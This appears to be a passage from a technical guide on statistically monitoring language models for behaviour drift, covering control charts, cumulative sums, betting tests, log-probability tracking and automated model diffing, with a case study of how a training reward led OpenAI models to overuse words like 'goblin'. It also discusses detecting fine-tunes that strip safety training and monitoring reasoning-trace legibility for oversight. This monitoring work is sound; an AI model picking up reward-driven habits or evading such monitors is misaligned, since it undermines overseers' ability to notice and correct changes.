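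Word count probably did so well because of the particular models compared. The successor's outputs were about 2.7 times as long (284 tokens per text, up from 107) but more predictable, with perplexity over the whole collection falling from 7.46 to 5.83. Another measure might be the most sensitive for a different pair of models.

The many texts also came from only 44 different prompts, such as a request for a fictional book review, so each model must have answered each prompt about 500 times. The results are good evidence about those 44 prompts but little evidence about others.

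In a further experiment, the researchers added a line to Llama 3 70B's system prompt telling it to ignore the claim that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The average sentiment of its book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42. A line about the brightest and happiest model also lowered sentiment, to 0.48. Individual reviews looked normal, but the K-S test easily detected both changes with 3,000 reviews per set.

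### The same gap with two p-values

Two of these K-S comparisons have the same test statistic, 0.015, but different p-values. One compared two halves of text-babbage-001's output, each with 11,000 texts, and had a p-value of 0.233. The other compared mixtures with 1 and 5 per cent of the successor's texts, each with 22,000 texts, and had a p-value of 0.019.

A gap of 0.015 means that the shares of the two sets' texts below any given perplexity differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. Chance becomes a less plausible explanation for a gap of this size as the sets grow. By the formula above, the p-value is about 0.17 with 11,000 texts per set, 0.014 with 22,000 and 0.0001 with 44,000. The published values differ somewhat, partly because 0.015 is rounded.

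With enough texts, almost any change becomes statistically significant, even one that no reader would notice. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand how large an increase would matter, and report the estimated size alongside the p-value. For comparison, D was 0.365 between text-davinci-003 and its successor.

### Mixtures with a higher perplexity than either model

In one puzzling result from this study, replacing 1 per cent of text-davinci-003's texts with its successor's raised the perplexity of the whole collection from 7.46 to 8.95, although the successor's texts had a perplexity of only 5.83. Replacing 1 per cent of the successor's texts with text-davinci-003's raised perplexity from 5.83 to 6.70.

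The added texts themselves can't explain the jump in perplexity to 8.95. If the scores of individual tokens had stayed the same, the mixture's perplexity would lie between those of its parts, and the added texts would have needed a perplexity of about 8,000 to produce that value. But when the researchers scored each text separately, the 1 per cent mixture had almost the same distribution of perplexities as the pure set (D = 0.003, p = 1.000).

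Dima and colleagues do not explain it either. A plausible cause is that mixing changed the order of the texts, though this is an inference. The researchers calculated the perplexity of whole collections with llama.cpp, a program for running language models. According to a comment in its source code, reproduced by Rust Digger, the program splits its input into windows of fixed length and scores the second half of each. The study's token counts are consistent with windows of 1,024 tokens, each of which would hold about ten texts by text-davinci-003.

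GPT-2 would therefore have seen the preceding texts when it scored each one. If the pure files listed all book reviews together, one review would have helped GPT-2 predict the next, and any shuffling during mixing would have removed that help. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that more context typically lowers measured perplexity.

Two details fit this explanation. Perplexity changed smoothly from one mixture to the next and jumped only between mixed and pure sets. The jump was also larger for text-davinci-003, whose texts were shorter, so their perplexity would have depended more on the neighbouring texts. Shuffling a pure file and scoring it again would show whether the explanation is correct.

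Whatever its cause, the increase from 7.46 to 8.95 (1.49) is nearly as large as the real difference between the two models (1.63). llama.cpp's *Perplexity* warns that its perplexity values depend strongly on implementation details. Scoring each response separately prevents neighbouring texts from affecting its score.

### Testing many measures at once

An evaluator who tests 11 measures at the 5 per cent level has a 43 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the measures are independent and nothing has changed. Repeating the tests every month raises that chance.

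The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 11 measures, a p-value must be below 0.05 / 11 = 0.0045 to be significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent, whether or not the measures are related. Gao and colleagues used it to combine three sets of prompts, dividing their significance level of 0.01 by three.

Correcting for multiple tests lowers sensitivity. In the mixtures of Dima and colleagues, the corrected tests on all 11 features other than perplexity detected every three-point step with 22,000 texts but no two-point steps. Word count alone detected most of the two-point steps, but the evaluator would have had to know in advance that it was the right feature to test.

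Fisher's method combines the p-values instead:

Ψ = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

If nothing has changed and the k tests are independent, Ψ follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value. Suppose three measures have p-values of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. None is significant, even without the Bonferroni correction. But Ψ is 13.9 and the combined p-value is 0.031, because three p-values this low are unlikely to occur together by chance.

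Fisher's method works best when several measures each change a little. If one measure out of 11 has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest are at 0.5, Fisher's combined p-value is 0.19, so it misses the change, while the Bonferroni correction detects it. Kaplan found something similar in a preliminary test of seven aspects of alignment, where an overall score did not change although two aspects had clearly shifted.

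Fisher's method can overstate the evidence when the p-values it combines are not independent. If an evaluator counts characters, words and tokens, all three will rise together. Three p-values of 0.08 would combine to 0.019, although the evaluator has measured length three times and the evidence is no stronger than 0.08. Dima and colleagues combined word count, sentiment and MTLD, which they call "arguably independent". But word count and sentiment are probably related, because the sentiment score adds up the weights of individual words, so longer texts can reach more extreme scores.

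Random relabelling on a probe set avoids the assumption that the measures are independent. For each prompt, a program swaps the old and new results on all measures together with probability one half. It then recalculates the p-values and Ψ. After several thousand repetitions, the combined p-value is the share of repetitions in which Ψ was at least as large as in the real data. Swapping the measures together preserves the correlations between them, so including three measures that all reflect length no longer makes the evidence look stronger.

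## Setting alarms for repeated evaluations

A single comparison of September with October can raise at most one false alarm, but routine evaluation repeats the comparison for as long as the model is in use, and each repetition can raise another. If an evaluator tests an unchanged model daily at the 5 per cent level and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent.

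The tests are rarely independent, because they usually share one baseline. If the baseline responses happened to be short, every later comparison is biased upwards and false alarms come in clusters. The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve the problem of false alarms from repeated testing, because it requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and a year of daily tests would require a p-value below 0.00014.

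A more useful measure is the average run length, which is the expected number of evaluation runs up to and including the first alarm. It should be long while the model is unchanged and short after a real change. With independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the average run length for an unchanged model is only 1/0.05 = 20 runs.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. To use one here, the evaluator first runs the probe set many times on the unchanged model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the run averages. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the mean is 180 tokens and the standard deviation is 10, any later run that averages below 150 or above 210 tokens raises an alarm. The standard deviation has to come from whole runs on different days, because the spread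 between individual responses doesn't measure how much the run averages vary.

If the run averages follow a bell curve, an unchanged model crosses one of the two limits about once in 370 runs, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by the statistics software company SigmaXL. It crosses the upper limit about once in 741.

Control charts detect large jumps quickly but small ones slowly. If the average response grows by 40 tokens, from 180 to 220, the next run has an 84 per cent chance of crossing the upper limit of 210. If it grows by only 10 tokens, or one standard deviation, the limit is still two standard deviations above the new average. Each run then has a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing it, so the alarm takes about 44 runs on average. Twenty runs in a row at around 190 tokens would be strong evidence of a change, but they wouldn't set off the alarm because the chart only compares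 individual runs with the limit.

### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive runs:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the average of run t minus the baseline mean, divided by the baseline standard deviation. The sum starts at 0, and an alarm goes off when it exceeds a threshold, h. Subtracting the allowance, k, after each run means the sum tends to fall while the model is unchanged.

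In this invented example, the true average has risen from 180 to 190 tokens, k is 0.5 and h is 4.

| Run | Average tokens | z | S |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 186 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 179 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 194 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 197 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 188 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 190 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 199 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The alarm goes off at the seventh run, although no run was close to 210 tokens. If every run had been at exactly 190 tokens, the sum would have grown by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each time. It would have reached 4.0 at the eighth run and exceeded the threshold at the ninth.

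Without the floor at zero, 100 quiet runs would lower the sum to about −50, and after a later rise of one standard deviation, the sum would take another 100 runs to return to zero. For measures that fall as complexity rises, such as the Flesch score, the evaluator reverses the sign of z.

In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that the best allowance is half the size of the rise the evaluator wants to detect. Among all charts with the same average run length on an unchanged process, the chart with this allowance detects a rise of that size soonest. A chart with a small allowance reacts slowly to large jumps, so it makes sense to keep the three-standard-deviation limit as well.

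The comparison between 9 runs and 44 slightly flatters the cumulative sum, because with h = 4 it also raises false alarms more often than the upper limit does. David Siegmund's approximation gives the average run length:

ARL ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Δ is the true rise in standard deviations minus k, and b is h + 1.166. For an unchanged model, Δ is −0.5 and the average time to a false alarm is about 338 runs, compared with 741 for the upper limit. Raising h to 5 increases this average to about 938 runs, and the cumulative sum still detects a rise of one standard deviation after 10 runs on average.

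These figures hold only if the evaluator knows the baseline exactly. With ten baseline runs, the estimated mean has a standard error of 3.2 tokens. If the estimate is too low by that amount, every run of the unchanged model looks slightly long, and with h = 4 a false alarm occurs about every 56 runs instead of every 338. Machine-learning researchers often use a version of the cumulative sum called the Page–Hinkley test, but *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) finds that their literature hardly discusses the process's normal variation.

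The assumption that the data follow a normal distribution can also fail. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses cumulative sums within a single response to detect when a model starts hallucinating. A version that assumed its 33 features were normally distributed took 41 tokens to react, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.3. The paper attributes the delay to the poor fit of that assumption. Averages over hundreds of prompts are much closer to normal, but the number of unreadable traces per run may not be. An evaluator can check by resampling the baseline runs thousands of times and counting how often the alarm goes off.

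### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An anytime-valid test keeps its false alarm rate even if the evaluator checks the result after every response and stops whenever the result looks convincing. The usual way to build one is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

Suppose an evaluator has one stored response from September for each of many prompts and collects a new response to each. If the model is unchanged, each new response is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the stored one. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the new response is longer and by 0.8 whenever it is shorter. For an unchanged model, the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent, however many responses the evaluator collects.

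If 60 per cent of the new responses are longer, the stake typically grows by 2 per cent per prompt and reaches 20 after about 149 prompts. Each stored response can be used only once, because if one happened to be short, most new answers to that prompt would be longer even if the model had not changed.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies this betting method to any score between 0 and 1. A small neural network learns from earlier responses how to place the next bet. The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 responses, and false alarms stayed below 5 per cent. The researchers scored responses for toxicity, but response length as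 a share of the permitted maximum would also fit the method. A tolerance setting lets the test ignore differences too small to matter.

A simple bet is slower to detect a change that comes after a long quiet period. In the example, the stake has typically shrunk to about 1/27,000 after 500 prompts without a change. If the model then changed, the alarm would take about 656 prompts to go off instead of 149.

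Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by adding a fresh stake of 1 at every step:

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (1 + λ r_t)

λ is the size of the bet. The return, r_t, is the score of the new text minus the average score of a fixed set of earlier texts. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 365, the average run length for an unchanged system is at least 365. Strictly, this guarantee holds only as the set of earlier texts grows, but in their experiments 30 texts were enough.

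The scoring rule can change as evidence comes in, as long as it uses only past data. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the texts. When the share of reviews mentioning ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent in a stream of restaurant reviews, the model learned to propose questions about ambience.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to a program that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from 60 days before and after a known model update that had made the drafts more concise. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update much sooner than monitors with fixed scores, which were distances between embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). Rheumatologists said the new drafts were better structured and contained less unnecessary information, so they welcomed this fall in one kind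 of complexity. Because the drafts had become shorter, a plain word count might have done as well as the learned monitors, but the fixed scores did not include one.

Betting can also reduce the cost of human ratings. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), an automated predictor scores every prompt, people label only some, and each label corrects the predictor's average. If an automated grader gives a set of traces an average legibility of 0.95, and a person gives 0.75 to a randomly chosen trace that the grader scored 1.00, the estimate from that label is 0.95 + (0.75 − 1.00) = 0.70. The test bets on these estimates as they arrive, so the evaluator can stop paying for ratings once the evidence is strong enough.

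### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline stays the same until the evaluator replaces it. A rolling baseline consists of the most recent runs, such as the last 20, so it changes with each new run.

Suppose responses grow by a tenth of a token per daily run. The last 20 runs, which form the rolling baseline, are on average 10.5 runs old, so the newest run is only about one token longer than the baseline. After a year, responses are 36 tokens longer than at the start, a rise of 20 per cent, but the difference from the rolling baseline is still about one token. With a fixed baseline, k = 0.5 and h = 4, the cumulative sum would raise an alarm at run 78 if every run fell exactly on the trend. By then, responses would have grown by less than 8 tokens.

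Rolling baselines also adjust to sudden rises, only more slowly. After 20 runs, the window contains only runs from after the change, so an evaluator who ignores the first alarms may not get any others. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a related problem in a betting test. After a change, the test's p-values drift back towards those of an unchanged system, and because the test adapts its bets to these p-values, the bets become weaker.

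Fixed baselines can instead raise alarms over expected changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another. Fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms over ordinary learning. Rolling limits avoided this and detected abrupt changes, but largely missed gradual ones. The researchers suspect that every monitor faces this trade-off.

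The trade-off is less severe for an evaluator who reruns a probe set on a model that is supposed to stay the same, because the evaluator doesn't have to allow for ordinary learning. A fixed baseline for each model version is the better default there, with a rolling baseline alongside it to show when a sudden change happened. The evaluator should also compare each new version with the first baseline, because otherwise each release resets the comparison and a long series of small increases goes unnoticed.

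### Log Probability Tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitors a service by sending it the prompt "x" once an hour, requesting one token of output and recording the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A service might answer with the same word every time while the probability of that word falls from 0.91 to 0.88, a change that the text alone would not reveal.

Log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over 24 hours and compares it with the average for the previous 24 hours. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference across tokens. The method raises an alarm only when the statistic exceeds 1.0 and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

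To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models and calculated how often an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one. By chance, this would happen half the time.

| Method | Score | Cost per year, hourly |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

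Log probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights. The discrepancy test could detect the removal of weights only when about half of them were gone. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses few resources and changes the model much less.

The method flagged 37 suspected changes in live services, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. It flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the 37, so the share of false alarms is unknown, although a threshold of 12 standard deviations should keep it low. The alarm rule uses only rolling baselines, so it would probably miss a gradual change.

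These alarms do not show whether outputs became more complex, because the first token after "x" contains almost no information about the length or legibility of other answers. At one flagged endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer. The alarms could also miss a change that shortens responses by making the end-of-text token more likely, because the first token might stay the same. The researchers consider such cases rare. An alarm is a good reason to run the full probe set early, but the set is still worth running when there is no alarm.

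Only 23 per cent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents an alternative that needs only the output text and tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

### Choosing a threshold

A manual from SAS, a statistics software company, lists three ways to design a cumulative sum: by average run length, by error probability or by economic cost. Designing by economic cost requires a price for each false alarm and for each day that a real change goes undetected.

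Suppose the evaluator runs the probe set daily and expects one real rise a year, of one standard deviation. Each false alarm costs $500 in staff time to investigate. The run lengths come from Siegmund's approximation with k = 0.5.

| Threshold h | Runs between false alarms | Runs to detect the rise | Yearly cost at $200 per day of delay | Yearly cost at $2,000 per day |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
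| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | $5,600 | $13,500 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | $2,800 | $14,300 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | $2,200 | $17,200 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | $2,300 | $20,900 |

Raising the threshold h by one delays detection by only about two runs and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. A threshold of 4 or 5 is therefore reasonable when the only harm is a larger bill. If delay is ten times as harmful, a threshold of 2 is the best of the four, even with nine false alarms a year.

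Missed changes can be harmful. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. The harm from unreadable reasoning traces is harder to estimate, but if people rely on the traces for oversight, that is a reason to set a low threshold. False alarms can also do harm, because staff who investigate too many of them may stop taking alarms seriously.

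Tracking several measures requires a higher threshold. If 11 independent measures each have a cumulative sum with a threshold of h = 4, one of them raises a false alarm about every 31 runs. Raising h to 7 reduces this to about one every 640 runs, but a rise of one standard deviation in a single measure then takes 14 runs to detect.

Thresholds from one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini for detecting performance drift in conversations, then applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative sum detected the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected it in 11 and 16 conversations, respectively, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift.

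Published rules of thumb need checking for the same reason, especially when they come from companies that sell monitoring. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) originally recommended fixed numbers of repeated runs for audits of which brands chatbots recommend. The protocol is part of a commercial product from a company Żatuchin belongs to. A corrected version withdrew the recommendations because the figures behind them had come from a synthetic data generator. On real data, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 (where 1 is perfect) across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question. Żatuchin now advises calculating the number of runs from a pilot study. Most vendors don't document their claims about thresholds and early warning well enough for anyone to find such an error.

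Responses to an alarm can also vary in severity. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests options that range from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature. The easiest first step is to rerun the probe set. If a single run of an unchanged model has a 2.3 per cent chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the baseline, the chance that two independent runs both do so is 0.05 per cent. A real rise of three standard deviations would exceed that threshold in both runs 71 per cent of the time.

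## Finding changes that the chosen measures miss

Control charts and betting tests detect changes only in the measures they track. Suppose a model starts to call a software bug a "gremlin" in one response out of 2,000. The word count stays the same, and the extra syllable lowers the Flesch score of a 180-word response by 0.47 points, so the average over all responses falls by about 0.0002 points. Surprisal and novelty scores may rise for the affected responses, but averaging over all responses shrinks those increases too.

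OpenAI's models developed a habit of this kind in late 2025. The company says no failing evaluation or jump in a training metric revealed it.

### How OpenAI traced the creature words

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The complaints were about tone, so the check might have missed both words without the researcher's request. The counts came from live traffic, so a change in what users asked for could also have contributed to the increases. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

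With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger rise. This time the company looked at which personality users had selected for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for "playful use of language". It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

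- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Nerdy responses therefore had 26.7 / 0.342, or about 78, times as many mentions per response as the rest.

OpenAI argues that if the habit of mentioning goblins were a fashion from the internet, it would have spread more evenly. Its concentration in the nerdy setting is good evidence that the setting had something to do with it, but doesn't show that training caused it. The setting's prompt encouraged playfulness, which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about goblins more. OpenAI suspected training because mentions seemed to increase from release to release.

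OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that fits the reported result is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them, and a reward with no preference would produce a result at least this strong only 1.3 per cent of the time. Chance is a little more plausible if the audit covered many rewards, because OpenAI picked out the most striking one. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the surrounding style, since outputs with goblins may have been more playful. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word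 and scoring the same output again would show whether the reward favoured the word itself.

### How the habit spread beyond one setting

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if mentions doubled from 4 to 8 per 100 responses with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 per 100 without it.

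The measured parallel rise suggests, but does not prove, that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. Anything else in the same training run that favoured creature words would also have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward caused both increases, but OpenAI reports no such run.

In experiments on small models, this kind of transfer sometimes happens. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers that always included the word "Goblin". They trained each copy under a single system prompt, then tested it under others. A copy trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts, but with some training prompts the habit was largely limited to the prompt used in training.

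Zhao and colleagues trained models using 15 system prompts and four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattering users. Habits spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default state and how far a habit stayed confined to its training prompt averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Training a model on one behaviour without a system prompt also increased the spread of habits it later learned under other prompts. The goblin experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible but don't confirm it, because they used fine-tuning on examples rather than reinforcement learning.

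OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop in which the reward makes creature words more common in the model's outputs during training, and fine-tuning on some of those outputs makes the model use them even more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search shows that the words had reached the data, but not how much of the later increase came from fine-tuning on it.

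In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. If former Nerdy users had simply switched to other settings and seen "goblin" at the usual rate for those settings, mentions of the word would have fallen by about two-thirds. This drop shows what the setting contributed, but it is little evidence of the reward's effect, because the reward had already shaped that model during training.

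GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy setting. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the fix came too late. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. Because it made both changes, it won't be able to tell from a later fall which mattered more. OpenAI also added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning a list of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

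All of this is the developer's own account, and outsiders can't check the traffic shares or the reward audit. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) reproduces posts from people whose assistants kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", and anyone could read the Codex instruction. This public evidence supports the claim that the habit existed, but not the developer's explanation of where it came from.

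### Counting every word

An evaluator can check every word instead of guessing which ones have become more common. For each word, a program compares the share of old responses that contain it with the share of new responses that do, then ranks the words by how much their share has grown. Counting responses rather than occurrences prevents one fairy tale that contains "goblin" 50 times from dominating the result.

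Most words are rare, so detecting a change in how often one appears can take many responses. Suppose one response in 5,000 contained "goblin" before the rise of 175 per cent. An evaluator who tests only this word at the 5 per cent level needs about 45,000 responses from each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Testing 10,000 words with a Bonferroni correction increases this to about 170,000, nearly four times as many as when the evaluator knows which word to look for. "Gremlin", which rose by only 52 per cent, would take about 360,000 responses from each version, even if it started out as common as "goblin" and the evaluator tested no other word.

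A large provider has plenty of responses, but an outsider who runs 400 prompts ten times each has only 4,000. Those would contain an average of 0.8 mentions of goblins before the rise and 2.2 after it.

Breaking the results down by user setting can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. If the goblins were as concentrated as they were in GPT-5.4, detecting the same rise would take about 1,700 responses per version under the Nerdy prompt, compared with about 133,000 under the other settings. A probe set that uses only the default prompt is therefore a poor way to find habits like this one, so it makes sense to run at least part of the set under every personality the service offers.

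More frequent use of a word isn't necessarily a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly connected to what the situation requires. Technical terms often have to recur, and reassurance may suit someone who has just described a personal problem. The paper recommends comparing the output with language that serves a similar purpose and audience. For OpenAI's frogs, this meant reading the sentences that mentioned them.

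In one study that Wu and colleagues review, Kobak and others used the same approach to detect the influence of language models on scientific writing. They tracked the vocabulary of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and estimated, from the excess of certain words, that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts. The estimate relied on having so much text, and it can't identify which abstracts a model had processed.

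Word counts should also have exact dates. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced it three days later, under the same name, with a version intended to repeat itself less. A baseline built from that service's September outputs could therefore mix two models.

### Having a model describe the differences

Researchers can't tell from a list of single words that a model now qualifies every claim or answers personal questions like a questionnaire. To find such changes, they have a language model read outputs from both versions of the model and propose differences, then test each proposed difference on outputs that the proposing model has not seen.

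Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, do this in five steps:

1. Group the prompts by topic and have both versions answer them, with up to 112 tokens per response.
2. Show GPT-5 20 responses from each version for one group and ask it to describe how they differ.
3. Give a second model, the judge, this description and one response to another prompt from the same group, without saying which version wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the old version as described. Repeat this for many responses.
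4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two versions by more than chance, after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent.
5. Have GPT-5 summarise the accepted descriptions as a list of themes.

The AUC measures separation as the probability that the judge scores a random response from the old version higher than a random response from the new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

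In a trial with known answers, the researchers told one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone interested in art. They ran each persona four times and tried to identify it from prompts about other subjects. Nearly 99 per cent of the prompt groups produced an accepted description, with an average AUC of 0.94. A separate model judged whether each description matched the persona. Every run had at least one match, but on average only 65 per cent of the groups produced one. The other descriptions were usually related to the persona but less specific, so a description can pass the statistical test and still miss the main change.

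Pope and colleagues then compared each of three models with an altered version of it. One altered version was trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, another had ten facts edited directly in its weights, and the third was trained to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

| Change | Statements about values and personality (135 tested) | Sentences to complete (50 tested) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15 tested) |
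| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Reasoning traces | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Ten edited facts | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The edited facts had the strangest effects. One edit made the model answer that a man had lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then brought up Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics in answers to unrelated prompts, and treated personal statements as items on a psychological questionnaire. These changes appeared in its longer answers, but scores on a standard test that compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" changed by just 0.015 or so on average.

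The procedure needs two changes to detect increases in output complexity. Its instructions to GPT-5 emphasize content and meaning over style or formatting, which would steer it away from many of the relevant differences. The 112-token cap on responses also hides any growth past that length. Neither is hard to change, although longer responses would cost more to judge. The published version cost about 9 cents per description, or $18 for 200, not counting the cost of generating the responses.

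### Comparing ways to find differences

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of responses. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini writes one description for each group. The method discards groups in which fewer than 65 per cent of the differences are in the same direction.

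The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The method runs the responses of both models through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looks for features that are active more often for one set of responses. Gemini then describes those features. Neither method requires access to the internals of the models being compared.

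Descriptions then have to hold up on 500 new prompts. For each pair of responses, a judge decides which one shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does:

Frequency = pairs in which the judge picks either response / all pairs

Accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the predicted model / pairs in which the judge picks either response

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that occurs in 10 per cent of pairs and always in the predicted model scores 0.1. So does one that occurs in every pair but points to the right model only 55 per cent of the time. It is better to report frequency and accuracy separately, so that readers can tell a rare but clear difference from one that barely exists.

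The researchers added three more criteria. The first, acceptance rate, is the share of descriptions that the judge confirms on the data that produced them. For the other two, three language models rated how interesting and how abstract each description was, from 1 to 5. For example, a remark about punctuation counts as concrete, and one about reasoning strategy counts as abstract.

The two methods were about equally accurate overall, and their descriptions applied about equally often. The first produced more abstract descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Only the first detected that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave far shorter answers, averaging 68.1 tokens compared with 495.8 for the original. A simple token count would have found this immediately, so automated comparison works best as an addition to ordinary measures. Both methods found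 that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. The first method's description of this had an accuracy of 100 per cent but a frequency of 3.4 per cent, so the accuracy figure is based on 17 pairs.

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a later preview. Both methods detected more tables in the preview, a change that measures of vocabulary or sentence length would have missed. A direct count confirmed the increase, with tables in 13.9 per cent of the preview's responses, up from 0.7 per cent. Equations also became more common, rising from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Many of the other descriptions were weaker. Average accuracy for this pair was 63 per cent for the first method and 72 per cent for the second, where guessing would give 50.

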